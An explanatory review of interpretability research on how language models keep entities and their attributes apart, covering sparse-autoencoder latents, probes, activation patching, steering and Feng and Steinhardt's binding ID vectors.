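# Generic entity-tracking features in language models and how they change with model size

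## What it takes to keep several entities apart

Entity tracking is a language model's ability to keep the facts about one person, object or place in a text separate from the facts about another. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use the example of a text that states "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and then "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by the question "Which city does Bob live in?" The answer is Bangkok.

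Suppose a model stored the words Alice, France, Bob and Thailand as an unordered set, along with the facts that Paris is the capital of France and Bangkok the capital of Thailand. It still could not determine which city Bob lives in, because the set does not link Bob to Thailand and would equally fit a text in which Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Two people and two countries allow only two one-to-one pairings, so a guess would be right half the time, but five people and five countries allow 120.

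Researchers call Alice and Bob entities, the countries their attributes, and the link between an entity and its own attribute binding. The binding problem is the question of how a system makes that link. Psychologists first posed it about human perception, asking how people can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle when both pairs have the same colours and shapes.

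A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but not where the Alice in a particular text lives, since the next text may put her in Peru. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding must happen in the activations, the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text.

A model could keep entities apart by tagging them. It could put one tag on Alice and France and another on Bob and Thailand, then find Bob's country by looking for the one whose tag matches his. The tags need not depend on names, since "first entity" and "second entity" would work for any two people in any text. The two main candidates for such generic markers are binding ID vectors, which mark an entity and its attribute as a pair, and first-entity latents, which respond to whichever character a text introduces first.

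### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

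h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h stands for the vectors at all token positions, Attn for the layer's attention part and MLP for its feed-forward part. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so what an early layer added stays available unless a later layer cancels it. One vector can also carry several pieces of information as a sum, such as "Alice" plus "first entity".

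The feed-forward part works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more of the content at that key's position the head copies to the current position. If the tag hypothesis is right, the query at the end of the question about Bob matches Bob's tag, so the head copies from the position of Thailand.

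Attention in these models only covers the current and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at "Alice" cannot contain her country, "France", which comes later in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that the residual stream there can still contain an address, which a later position associates with the country. Generic markers are plausible in good part because the model can assign "first entity" to Alice before it has any fact about her.

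### Neurons, latents and directions

People often say "neuron" for three different things, and for this subject the difference matters a good deal.

A neuron, in the strict sense, is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. Because it is part of the model itself, a researcher can read its value without training anything. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. The residual stream poses a further difficulty because no operation there singles out individual coordinates, so a feature may lie along any direction.

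A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations. The SAE rewrites an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z is the list of weights and D(z) the vector that the SAE rebuilds from them. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets how hard. Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. Researchers name a latent afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it fires.

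Latents have two problems of their own that complicate comparisons between small and large models. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A general latent can also fail to activate where it should because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" if the dictionary has a latent for "short" alone. Each model usually gets its own SAE, so if a first-entity latent appears only in the large model's dictionary, the small model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have failed to isolate it.

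Researchers can also choose a distinction in advance and use labelled examples to find a direction for it. One simple way is to average the residual stream over many second-named entities and subtract the average over many first-named ones. With enough examples, the particular names cancel out, leaving whatever distinguishes "second" from "first" in general. Feng and Steinhardt estimate differences between binding ID vectors in roughly this way. Several such directions span a subspace. This method is more targeted than an SAE, but it can only find distinctions that someone has labelled.

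Most evidence about generic entity markers concerns latents and directions. A finding about a latent or a direction does not show that the model has a single "first-entity neuron".

### What probes, patching and steering can show

Why look inside the model at all, when one could just count its right and wrong answers? Ravulapalli and Chadha give a neat reason. Let s be the probability that the model has retained the right attribute, a the probability that it gets at the attribute once retained, and b the accuracy of a blind guess. If the model guesses whenever either step fails, its accuracy is

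p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Only the product of s and a appears. A model that loses half its facts and always finds the rest scores exactly the same as one that keeps everything and finds it half the time. (They do not claim that transformers really work in these two steps. The formula shows what answers alone cannot settle.)

A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, trained to read information from a model's activations. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models lists of eight entities, each paired with a task, then some filler text, then a question about one entity. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its activations still picked the right task about 32 per cent of the time, averaged across 14 models. Choosing among the eight listed tasks at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. So for at least some of the wrong answers, the model's activations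 held the right pair.

A probe that outperforms the model does not by itself show that information was lost before the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model always gives the same answer, but its score for the runner-up determines the correct answer exactly. A probe is right every time that model is wrong, even though the output scores still contain the information. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, because the information can be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

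Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. For the Alice and Bob example it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original text and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries, say one that has Peru where the first has France.
3. Put the activations at "Peru" in place of those at "France", and hold the rest of the stored context fixed.
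4. Ask where Alice lives.

If the answer changes from Paris to Lima, the patched activations carry her country in a form that the model uses. If it stays Paris, they play no visible role in this answer. But patching replaces everything at a position, so it can't isolate the effect of the suspected marker.

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use to answer a particular question. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) shows this with lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Probes could read a character's trait from the next character's tokens, such as Alice's tallness from Bob's tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey then patched activations from a list in which Alice was tall into a list in which nobody was, and asked the model whether anyone was tall. Patching at Alice's tokens pushed the model towards "yes", but patching at Bob's tokens had almost no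 effect.

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses can be large. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs. An equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and a random set flipped 1 per cent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in an image model that counts objects, where some middle-layer positions influenced the count although probes could barely read it there.

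Steering is more precise because, in principle, it changes one suspected component of the activation and leaves the rest alone. The researcher adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream activation h, and the model continues from h + αv. In a separate run with six pairs per list, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight models away from the answer they had given and towards the one the probe had read, whenever the two differed. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 17 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length corrected far fewer errors, so the gain depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activation. Steering also made some correct answers wrong.

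Even successful steering is limited evidence. Barez and colleagues treat it as a sign of causal influence, but warn that a steering vector may act on several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The most convincing case for a generic marker would probably combine the methods, showing that the marker is readable, that changing it alone changes which attribute the model picks, and that a random change of the same size does not.

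### Recalling a fact and updating it

Everything so far concerns recall, where the text states a fact once and the model later has to return it. If the example also includes the sentence "Bob moves to Peru," the right answer is Lima. The model can't just find the country linked to Bob, because the text now links him to two. It has to treat the move as a change and use the new fact instead of the old one, which is still in the text with whatever marker it received.

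The term "entity tracking" covers both recall and updating, and results on one do not automatically carry over to the other. Ravulapalli and Chadha's trials contain no changes of state, and the researchers note that a perfect look-up table would pass every trial without any rule for how events alter facts. *Legible Failures* includes a small direct comparison. When a later instruction overwrote a pair, the probe's accuracy on wrong answers fell to near its random baseline, and stating the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help. The detailed figures come from one model of 1.4 billion parameters, so this is only weak evidence that updating is a separate problem.

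### Three questions, and three meanings of "scale"

The research on generic markers turns on three questions:

1. Do language models really use markers such as "first entity" that work whatever the name is?
2. Do these markers get better as models get larger?
3. How many entities can a model keep apart at once?

"Larger" in the second question means more parameters. "Better", or the common phrase that entity tracking "improves with scale", can mean at least three things. The marker may become clearer, so that swapping it changes the answer more reliably. It may transfer better, so that a vector taken from sentences about people and countries also works in sentences about shapes and colours. Or the model may handle more entity–attribute pairs in the text at once.

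There is no obvious reason why a model's entity markers should become more distinct, more numerous and usable across more types of text together. A model could have distinct markers for three entities but none for a tenth. It could also have a different set of distinct markers for each type of text, none of which work in the others.

Existing measurements differ in how they change with model size. Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping binding vectors worked more reliably in larger models, including those in the Pythia family, a series of models of different sizes. They tested transfer between tasks separately, in only one model of about 30 billion parameters, so that result doesn't show whether transfer improves with size. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured load in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the number of pairs at which recall broke down hardly changed.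 The two teams used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is enough to make a claim of "improvement with scale" hard to interpret without knowing what was measured.

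## Features that fire on the first character of a story

The plainest description of an entity marker that works for any name is in a comment in *Noa Nabeshima's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the forum LessWrong. Nabeshima (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on TinyModel contain "first entity" and "second entity" latents. TinyModel is a very small model, with four layers and 44 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English.

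Nabeshima's example is a story that opens "Once upon a time Tim met his friend Sally." Tim counts as the first entity and Sally as the second. One latent fires whenever Tim comes up again, and another fires whenever Sally does. In a story about Lily and her dog, the same two latents should fire on Lily and the dog.

The thread is dated 15 January 2025, but the comment may be somewhat later because people add to such threads over time. Someone wrote in a neighbouring comment that OpenAI's o1 was the only model that labelled latents decently, which fits a date around then.

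The comment contains no measurements. It doesn't report how many stories Nabeshima looked at, how often the latents fire on the wrong character, or whether they fire on "he" and "she" as well as on names. It also doesn't describe any experiment that changes the latents, so it can't show that TinyModel uses them.

### Pointers and Tim's hammer

Nabeshima also wonders whether language models build reusable "pointers" and compute with them. In programming, a pointer is a short value that gives the location of some data without containing the data itself. Here the pointer would be "first entity", and the data would be the name Tim and whatever else the model represents about him.

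Say the story continues "Tim had a new hammer" and a few sentences later reaches "Tim's". The model has to predict the next word. On the pointer hypothesis it would work roughly like this:

1. At each mention of Tim, the model writes "first entity" into the residual stream.
2. When the story shows that Tim has the hammer, the model writes "owned by first entity" at the token "hammer". Attention copies this mark to later mentions of the hammer.
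3. At the "'s" in "Tim's", attention brings in the information that the word just before is the first entity.
4. A single attention head searches from "'s" for a position with the mark "owned by first entity", finds the hammer, and copies the word "hammer" into the prediction.

The name Tim matters only in the first step, and the word "hammer" only in the last. The same steps would work for Lily's kite. Nabeshima argues that this is much more efficient than passing full identities around.

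Pointers may save less than they seem to. An attention head could use one fixed matrix to turn "Tim" into "owned by Tim" at the word "hammer", and the same matrix would work for "Lily" or any other name. But this scheme needs enough dimensions to distinguish all the names, whereas "first", "second" and "third" need very few. It would also fail in a story about two characters who are both called just "the boy". These are decent reasons for a model to learn pointers, and so to look for them in TinyModel, but they aren't evidence that TinyModel has them.

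The biggest gap is in step 2. Nabeshima recalls finding an "object owned by second entity" latent at some point, but had trouble finding it again. The hypothesis needs a latent of this kind more than any other, because a "first entity" mark on Tim does nothing by itself to connect him with the hammer. (Binding ID vectors, which researchers have studied in other models, bear on the same step.)

### Centered Entity features in GPT-2 Small

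According to the comment, pointers might also help explain how models solve indirect object identification, a standard test in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, does this and found features that look a good deal like pointers.

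The researchers trained SAEs on the attention outputs and the residual stream. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream. For each feed-forward layer, they trained a transcoder, a sparse network similar to an SAE that predicts the layer's output from its input. When the transcoders replace the feed-forward layers and the attention patterns stay fixed, the effect of one active latent on the next is a simple multiplication. The researchers could then add up what each latent contributed to the answer.

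In the sentence above, the token "Mary" activates what Ge and colleagues call Centered Entity features. These fire at the first occurrence of a name or object that seems important, marking it for possible later use. GPT-4's label for the feature describes people or objects likely to be the main topic of the article.

The model uses the mark at the end of the sentence. The second "John" matches the first, which lets the model detect that John was half of an "A and B" pair. This activates more features at the final "to", which direct the name mover heads (two attention heads in layer 9 that copy names) to a Centered Entity. The Centered Entity features at "Mary" supply the matching key, and the heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. As with Tim's hammer, the model searches using a general mark and retrieves the actual word last.

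Ge and colleagues then swapped the first two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The answer is still Mary and the same attention heads produce it, but the key features are different. Mary now comes after "and", so her token activates Consecutive Entity features, and the name mover heads attend to those. So even in one small model and one simple task, the marker depends on how the sentence introduces the name.

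Centered Entity features fire at the first mention of a name, while TinyModel's first-entity latents fire on the mentions that follow. The larger difference is that Centered Entity features mark important names, whereas TinyModel's latents track whichever entity came first. In a story that begins "A bus stopped. The driver yawned. Then Tim climbed on," a Centered Entity feature should fire on Tim's name, because this is its first mention and he is probably the main character. A first-entity latent should ignore Tim, who is the third entity, and fire on later mentions of the bus. If Sally boards next, her name might also get a Centered Entity mark, even though a text can have only one first entity. Ge and colleagues allow for this when they note that another Centered Entity earlier in a text could be a second correct answer.

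In "When Mary and John went to the store", Mary is both the first entity and an important new name, so the sentence fits both readings. The interpretation also rests on only two prompts, and Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis may not generalise beyond the inputs they chose. They worked out what the features do by adding up contributions, after removing the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. They did not switch off a Centered Entity feature to test whether GPT-2 Small would still answer "Mary".

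### Features for identity and familiarity

Many entity features do not depend on the order in which entities appear. Some respond to one particular person or place wherever the name appears in a text. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons like this and called them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

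They took 200 popular entities and ran many short prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded every MLP neuron and computed a score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here z is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level on unrelated prompts. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and steadily to the same entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of the entities.

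Yona and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons. When they multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, where 1 is normal, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the name of a person or place in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of an entity, and switched on the neuron for the missing name. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 per cent of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8 per cent when they switched on another entity's neuron.

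The experiments are strong evidence that single neurons can matter for entities, but the researchers chose the best strength for each entity separately, which may exaggerate the result. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other models they tried. The phrase "one identity" is slightly imprecise, because in their list Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy.

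An entity cell works in nearly the opposite way to a first-entity latent. The Obama neuron should respond to Obama whether a text names him first or fifth, and it gives the model access to facts it learned about him in training. The model has no such facts about Tim in a newly written story.

Other features do generalise across names, but they reflect how familiar the model is with each name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They searched the models' SAEs for latents that fire on one group but not the other.

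Their way of measuring generality would suit first-entity latents well. For each latent and each type of entity they took

s = (share of known entities on which it fires) − (share of unknown entities on which it fires)

For each latent, they took the lowest of its four scores, one per entity type, and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. A latent that works for players but fails for songs therefore ranks low. They repeated the search with the known and unknown entities swapped to find the best unknown-entity latent. In Gemma 2 2B, the two selected latents fired across all four types, and the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the unknown-entity latent.

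These latents also influence behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered refusals slightly, and in one example the model gave an invented birth date for a made-up athlete. The patterns were similar but less pronounced in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. So a language model can have a direction that applies to almost any name and affects its behaviour. But familiarity doesn't distinguish Tim from Sally, because the model has equally little information about both.

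### No known first-entity neuron

No published work appears to show a single MLP neuron that marks where an entity comes in the order of a text regardless of its name, so it is unclear whether TinyModel's latents are single neurons. Nabeshima describes SAE latents, as do Ge and colleagues. Bogdan and Lindsey report a lasting trace of the first entity in Qwen3-32B, again as a pattern across the residual stream.

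The newest evidence on order also comes from directions in activation space. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the residual stream at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector that reflects which fact came first. Because the change is measured after the question, it isn't direct evidence that the model marks order on the "Alice" or "Bob" tokens.

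The lack of a known neuron is weak evidence that none exists, because few people seem to have looked. A simple first check for TinyModel would be to compare the direction of the first-entity latent with the direction that each neuron writes into the residual stream, then see whether the closest neuron fires on the same tokens. A model may well spread the feature over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would suggest, but the entity cells show that this isn't certain.

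### Do features settle into fewer neurons as models grow?

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct study of how concentrated features are at different model sizes. It used sparse probes, which are classifiers that take at most k neurons as input. If a probe does well with k = 1, one neuron carries most of the information the probe needs. The study covered over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included programming languages, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, but not the order of entities.

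On average, larger models represented these features with fewer neurons, but the trend varied widely by type of feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew. Those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some of the simplest features of plain text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that model size has two opposing effects. A larger model learns rarer features and can give some of them their own neuron, but it can also split a broad feature among several narrower neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes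 more kinds of capitalized text.

A first-entity feature may be so basic that small models already have it and larger ones represent it in much the same way, as with parts of speech. Or it may split in larger models into separate features for "first person", "first object" and "first speaker in a dialogue". The sparse-probing results don't support one possibility over the other.

Removing a single neuron can also have less effect in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost only to French text and set one of them to zero in each model. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the prediction error on French rose by 8 per cent on average. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, it rose by 0.2 per cent. If removing a first-entity neuron from a large model had no visible effect, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks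 the feature.

More recent work doesn't fill the gap. The entity-cell study compares models from different families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zhou reports that order-of-mention vectors work in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the feature isn't limited to small models, but the experiments don't measure how many neurons carry it.

### When the dictionary changes and the model does not

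SAE results can also mislead because the researcher chooses the number of latents. Changing that number can make a general latent disappear even when the model stays the same.

*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also by Nabeshima, shows this in TinyModel itself, using SAEs of several sizes on the residual stream before the last layer. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on words for girls and women: female names, "she", "her", "girl" and, more rarely, "aunt" or "queen". The SAE with 1,000 latents has a very similar latent, but it often doesn't fire on the names Lily and Sue, which have their own latents. In larger SAEs, no latent fires on most female names. With 25,000 latents, the closest match to the original fires only on variants of "she".

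The gaps at Lily and Sue are a case of absorption, which happens because the SAE can use one fewer active latent if it folds "female" into the direction for "Lily". The complete break-up is an extreme form of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. TinyModel's weights are identical in every case, but someone who saw only the largest SAE might conclude that the model has no general representation of female names.

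The same could happen to a first-entity latent. TinyStories reuses a small set of names, so a large dictionary might learn separate latents for "Tim as first entity" and "Lily as first entity". The general latent would then stop firing on Tim and Lily, and perhaps disappear. This might also explain why the "owned by second entity" latent was so hard to find again, though nobody has tested this.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two related features separately, one latent can end up as a mixture of both, which the paper calls hedging. When there are enough latents for both, the result is absorption instead. A latent labelled "first entity" in a small SAE might therefore also partly represent "main character" or "grammatical subject", since these usually coincide in a children's story.

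Dictionary size also complicates comparisons between small and large models. If both get a dictionary of 25,000 latents and the large model has more features, its dictionary is narrower relative to the number of features, which makes hedging more likely. Using a bigger dictionary for the large model changes the relative width again, so neither choice guarantees a fair comparison.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to fix this. During training, they reconstruct the activations several times, mostly using only the first part of the list of latents. A later "Lily" latent is unavailable in those partial reconstructions, so the early latents have to represent Lily too. In TinyModel, a 25,000-latent SAE of this type kept a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original female-words latent. However, Matryoshka SAEs are less accurate. With the same number of active latents, one often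 reconstructs activations only about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. The early part of the list is also in effect a small dictionary, the kind in which hedging occurs.

### What a proper test would need

A researcher who wanted to establish that a latent marks the first entity would have to rule out several things that go along with being first. The most useful controls change one of them at a time:

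- Exchange the names and keep the rest of the text. If Sally now comes first, the latent should fire on Sally. With Zhou's vectors, reversing the two facts nearly reversed the vector: the cosine between the two versions was between −0.82 and −0.93 in three instruction-tuned models, where −1 would be an exact reversal.
- Match the positions. First-named characters tend to appear earlier in a text, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some latents that fire on a large share of tokens track position. The test should therefore compare mentions of Tim and Sally at the same distance from the start, with filler text where necessary.
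- Separate order from grammar. In "To Sally, Tim gave a hammer", Sally comes first but Tim is the subject.
- Separate order from importance. The story can introduce a minor character first and then spend nearly all its sentences on the second. A Centered Entity feature and a first-entity latent should come apart here.

One of Zhou's controls raises the further possibility that the model counts facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about Carol, the model's state was closer to the usual state for a second fact than to the usual state for a third in at least 96 per cent of cases. "Tim met his friend Sally" has two names in one sentence, so it would be a good test sentence for running this check on TinyModel.

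The score also depends on the comparison tokens. A latent that fires on any name will score very well at separating mentions of the first entity from random words. Separating them from mentions of the second and third entities is much harder. Even a high score can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in their test data, but in running text less than half of its activations were on those titles, and the rest were on section titles.

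An untrained model is another useful baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that, in many settings, the latents' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. So a latent that looks sensible in a handful of stories should also outperform the best candidate from a copy of the same model with random weights, and it should reappear in SAEs of other sizes.

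The final step is to change the latent and see how the model's output changes. The simplest version removes the first-entity direction wherever Tim is mentioned and checks whether the model starts to confuse his belongings with Sally's. Accuracy on facts about Sally should drop less, and removing another latent that fires equally often should have little effect. If removing the direction has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other parts of a transformer sometimes compensate for a missing one.

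Replacing one latent with another would be more informative than deleting it. If the pointer hypothesis is right, replacing "first entity" with "second entity" at the "'s" in "Tim's" should make the model continue with Sally's ball instead of Tim's hammer. Zhou ran a comparable experiment on questions about lists of four facts, adding a vector that should move the answer from one fact to another. Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended new answer in 84 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.01 per cent for random vectors of the same length. No one seems to have published such a test for the latents in TinyModel.

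## Vectors that tie an entity to its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models mark both an entity and its attribute with what they called binding IDs. The pointer hypothesis requires this kind of marking for Tim and his hammer. They posted their paper in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Much of the later work on binding in language models builds on it. Their main experiments use LLaMA-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and the capitals task, which consists of questions like the one about Alice and Bob.

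In a more exact form of the tag idea, the k-th pair gets an abstract label k, counting from 0, which the model stores with both the entity and the attribute. Alice and France share label 0, and Bob and Thailand share label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with his label. On this account, the model doesn't need any trace of Bob's name in the activation at "Thailand".

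To solve the task, a model could instead write "Alice's country" directly at "France", with no label in between, or use no marks and pick the country that most closely follows the name. Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions, factorizability and position independence, that distinguish their hypothesis from these alternatives.

### Factorizability

Feng and Steinhardt treat the residual stream at a token, across all layers, as a single activation. Factorizability means that, as far as the model's answers are concerned, this activation depends only on the entity or attribute and its label. An entity e with label k has activation Γ_E(e, k), and an attribute a with label k has activation Γ_A(a, k). For example, the activation at "France" should not depend on who lives there.

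The test uses one text in which Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, and another in which Carol is mentioned first and lives in Peru. Replacing the activation at "France" with the one at "Peru" should change the answer about Alice's city to Lima and leave the answer about Bob's as Bangkok. Replacing the activation at "Alice" with the one at "Carol" instead should make the model answer Paris when asked about Carol's city. LLaMA-30B followed this pattern.

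The activation at "Peru" came from a text about Carol. If it had encoded "Carol's country", transplanting it would not have helped answer a question about Alice. The label hypothesis predicts that the transplant works, however, because Carol's pair and Alice's pair both come first in their texts.

Feng and Steinhardt found a case where factorizability fails. They gave Tulu-13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, film reviews to classify with lettered options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then copied in activations from a text with the letters swapped, but only at the end of each option word and the whitespace after it. Those tokens were identical in the two texts, and "Negative" came first in both, so under the label hypothesis the answer should not have changed. The model switched its answer almost completely. For this task, it seems to have joined letter and option directly in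 one place.

A milder exception came from a task where the attributes were short biographies. Swapping the entities had the predicted effect, but swapping the attributes did not. This is unsurprising because the test replaced only the first token of each attribute, and the information in a biography is spread over many tokens.

### Position independence

If the label ties Alice to France, then moving Alice further from France should not matter. LLaMA models make this easy to test because of how they represent position. They use rotary position embedding, which computes the attention score between a token at position m and an earlier one at position n as

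score = (R_m W_q x_m)ᵀ (R_n W_k x_n)

Here x_m and x_n are the vectors at the two tokens, the matrices W_q and W_k turn them into a query and a key, and R_m and R_n rotate the results by angles that depend on position. Position enters only through these rotations and is not added to x at the start. A researcher can therefore leave Alice's activation unchanged and compute attention as if it were at Bob's position.

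Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two people and, in a separate test, those of the two countries. LLaMA-30B's answers barely changed, whereas a model that paired each name with the nearest country should have reversed its answers.

A country's position in the text did have a small effect on its score, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt think this is probably because rotary embedding weakens attention to distant tokens, which lowers the score of the country further from the question. To correct for this, they subtract each country's median score across questions about both people from its score on each question. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't add information about who lives where.

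This test is limited because the model had read the list in its normal order before the researchers moved anything. The result is evidence that the model doesn't match people to countries by raw position when it answers, but the model may well have used their order to assign the labels.

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that the two properties together imply labels. The argument is easiest to follow with Alice in France and Bob in Thailand:

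1. Take Bob's activation from a text in which he comes first, Γ_E(Bob, 0), and put it in Alice's place. Take Alice's from a text in which she comes second, Γ_E(Alice, 1), and put it in Bob's place. By factorizability, the model now links Bob with France and Alice with Thailand.
2. Exchange the apparent positions of the two people, so that Alice comes first again. By position independence, the links stay as they are.

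Alice and Bob are now back in their original positions, but the model links Alice to Thailand. The only remaining difference from the original is that Alice's activation comes from a text that named her second, and Bob's from a text that named him first. Something in those activations other than the names must determine the link.

### Splitting an activation into name and label

Factorizability leaves open how a name and a label combine. Γ_E(Alice, 1) and Γ_E(Bob, 1) might have nothing recognisable in common, in which case there would be no marker that works for any name. Feng and Steinhardt make the stronger assumption that the two parts simply add up:

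Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors f carry the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and the vectors b are the binding ID vectors. Entities and attributes have separate binding vectors, so Alice's need not resemble France's. The model only has to be able to match b_E(0) with b_A(0).

The sums alone do not determine b_E(0). One could add any fixed vector to every b_E and subtract it from every f_E, and all the activations would stay the same. But this has no effect on the difference between two labels,

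Δ_E(k) = b_E(k) − b_E(0)

and Feng and Steinhardt estimate it by subtracting averages over 500 texts with two pairs each. For people, the result equals

Δ_E(1) + (average f_E of second-named people − average f_E of first-named people)

Since the names are in random order, the part in brackets is close to zero. The same calculation for the countries gives Δ_A(1).

### Exchanging the labels

Feng and Steinhardt then steer the model with these vectors, which they call a mean intervention. To exchange the labels of the two countries, they add Δ_A(1) to the activation at "France" and subtract it from the one at "Thailand". If the additive form is right, France becomes

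f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

so it has Bob's label, and Thailand has Alice's. A question about Alice should then give Bangkok. The table shows LLaMA-30B's accuracy, with answers marked according to the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
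| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Feng and Steinhardt compare only the scores of the two cities, so a model that had lost the link between each person and their country would still be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.00 means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of labels restores the right answers, since Alice and France now share label 1 and Bob and Thailand share label 0. This recovery also makes it unlikely that the vectors simply damage the activations. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00.

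The scores include the correction for position, so they measure whether the model ranks the cities correctly once its bias toward one place in the list is removed. This is a little easier than producing the right answer without the correction.

Exchanging the labels also changes answers that require further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the text says only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question supplies a list of statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people with the labels untouched. Exchanging one set of labels lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28. A model that made its usual number of mistakes but mixed up the two people would score roughly 0.21 to 0.27, so the reversal again looks nearly complete. Exchanging both sets restored the scores to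 0.71 and 0.77.

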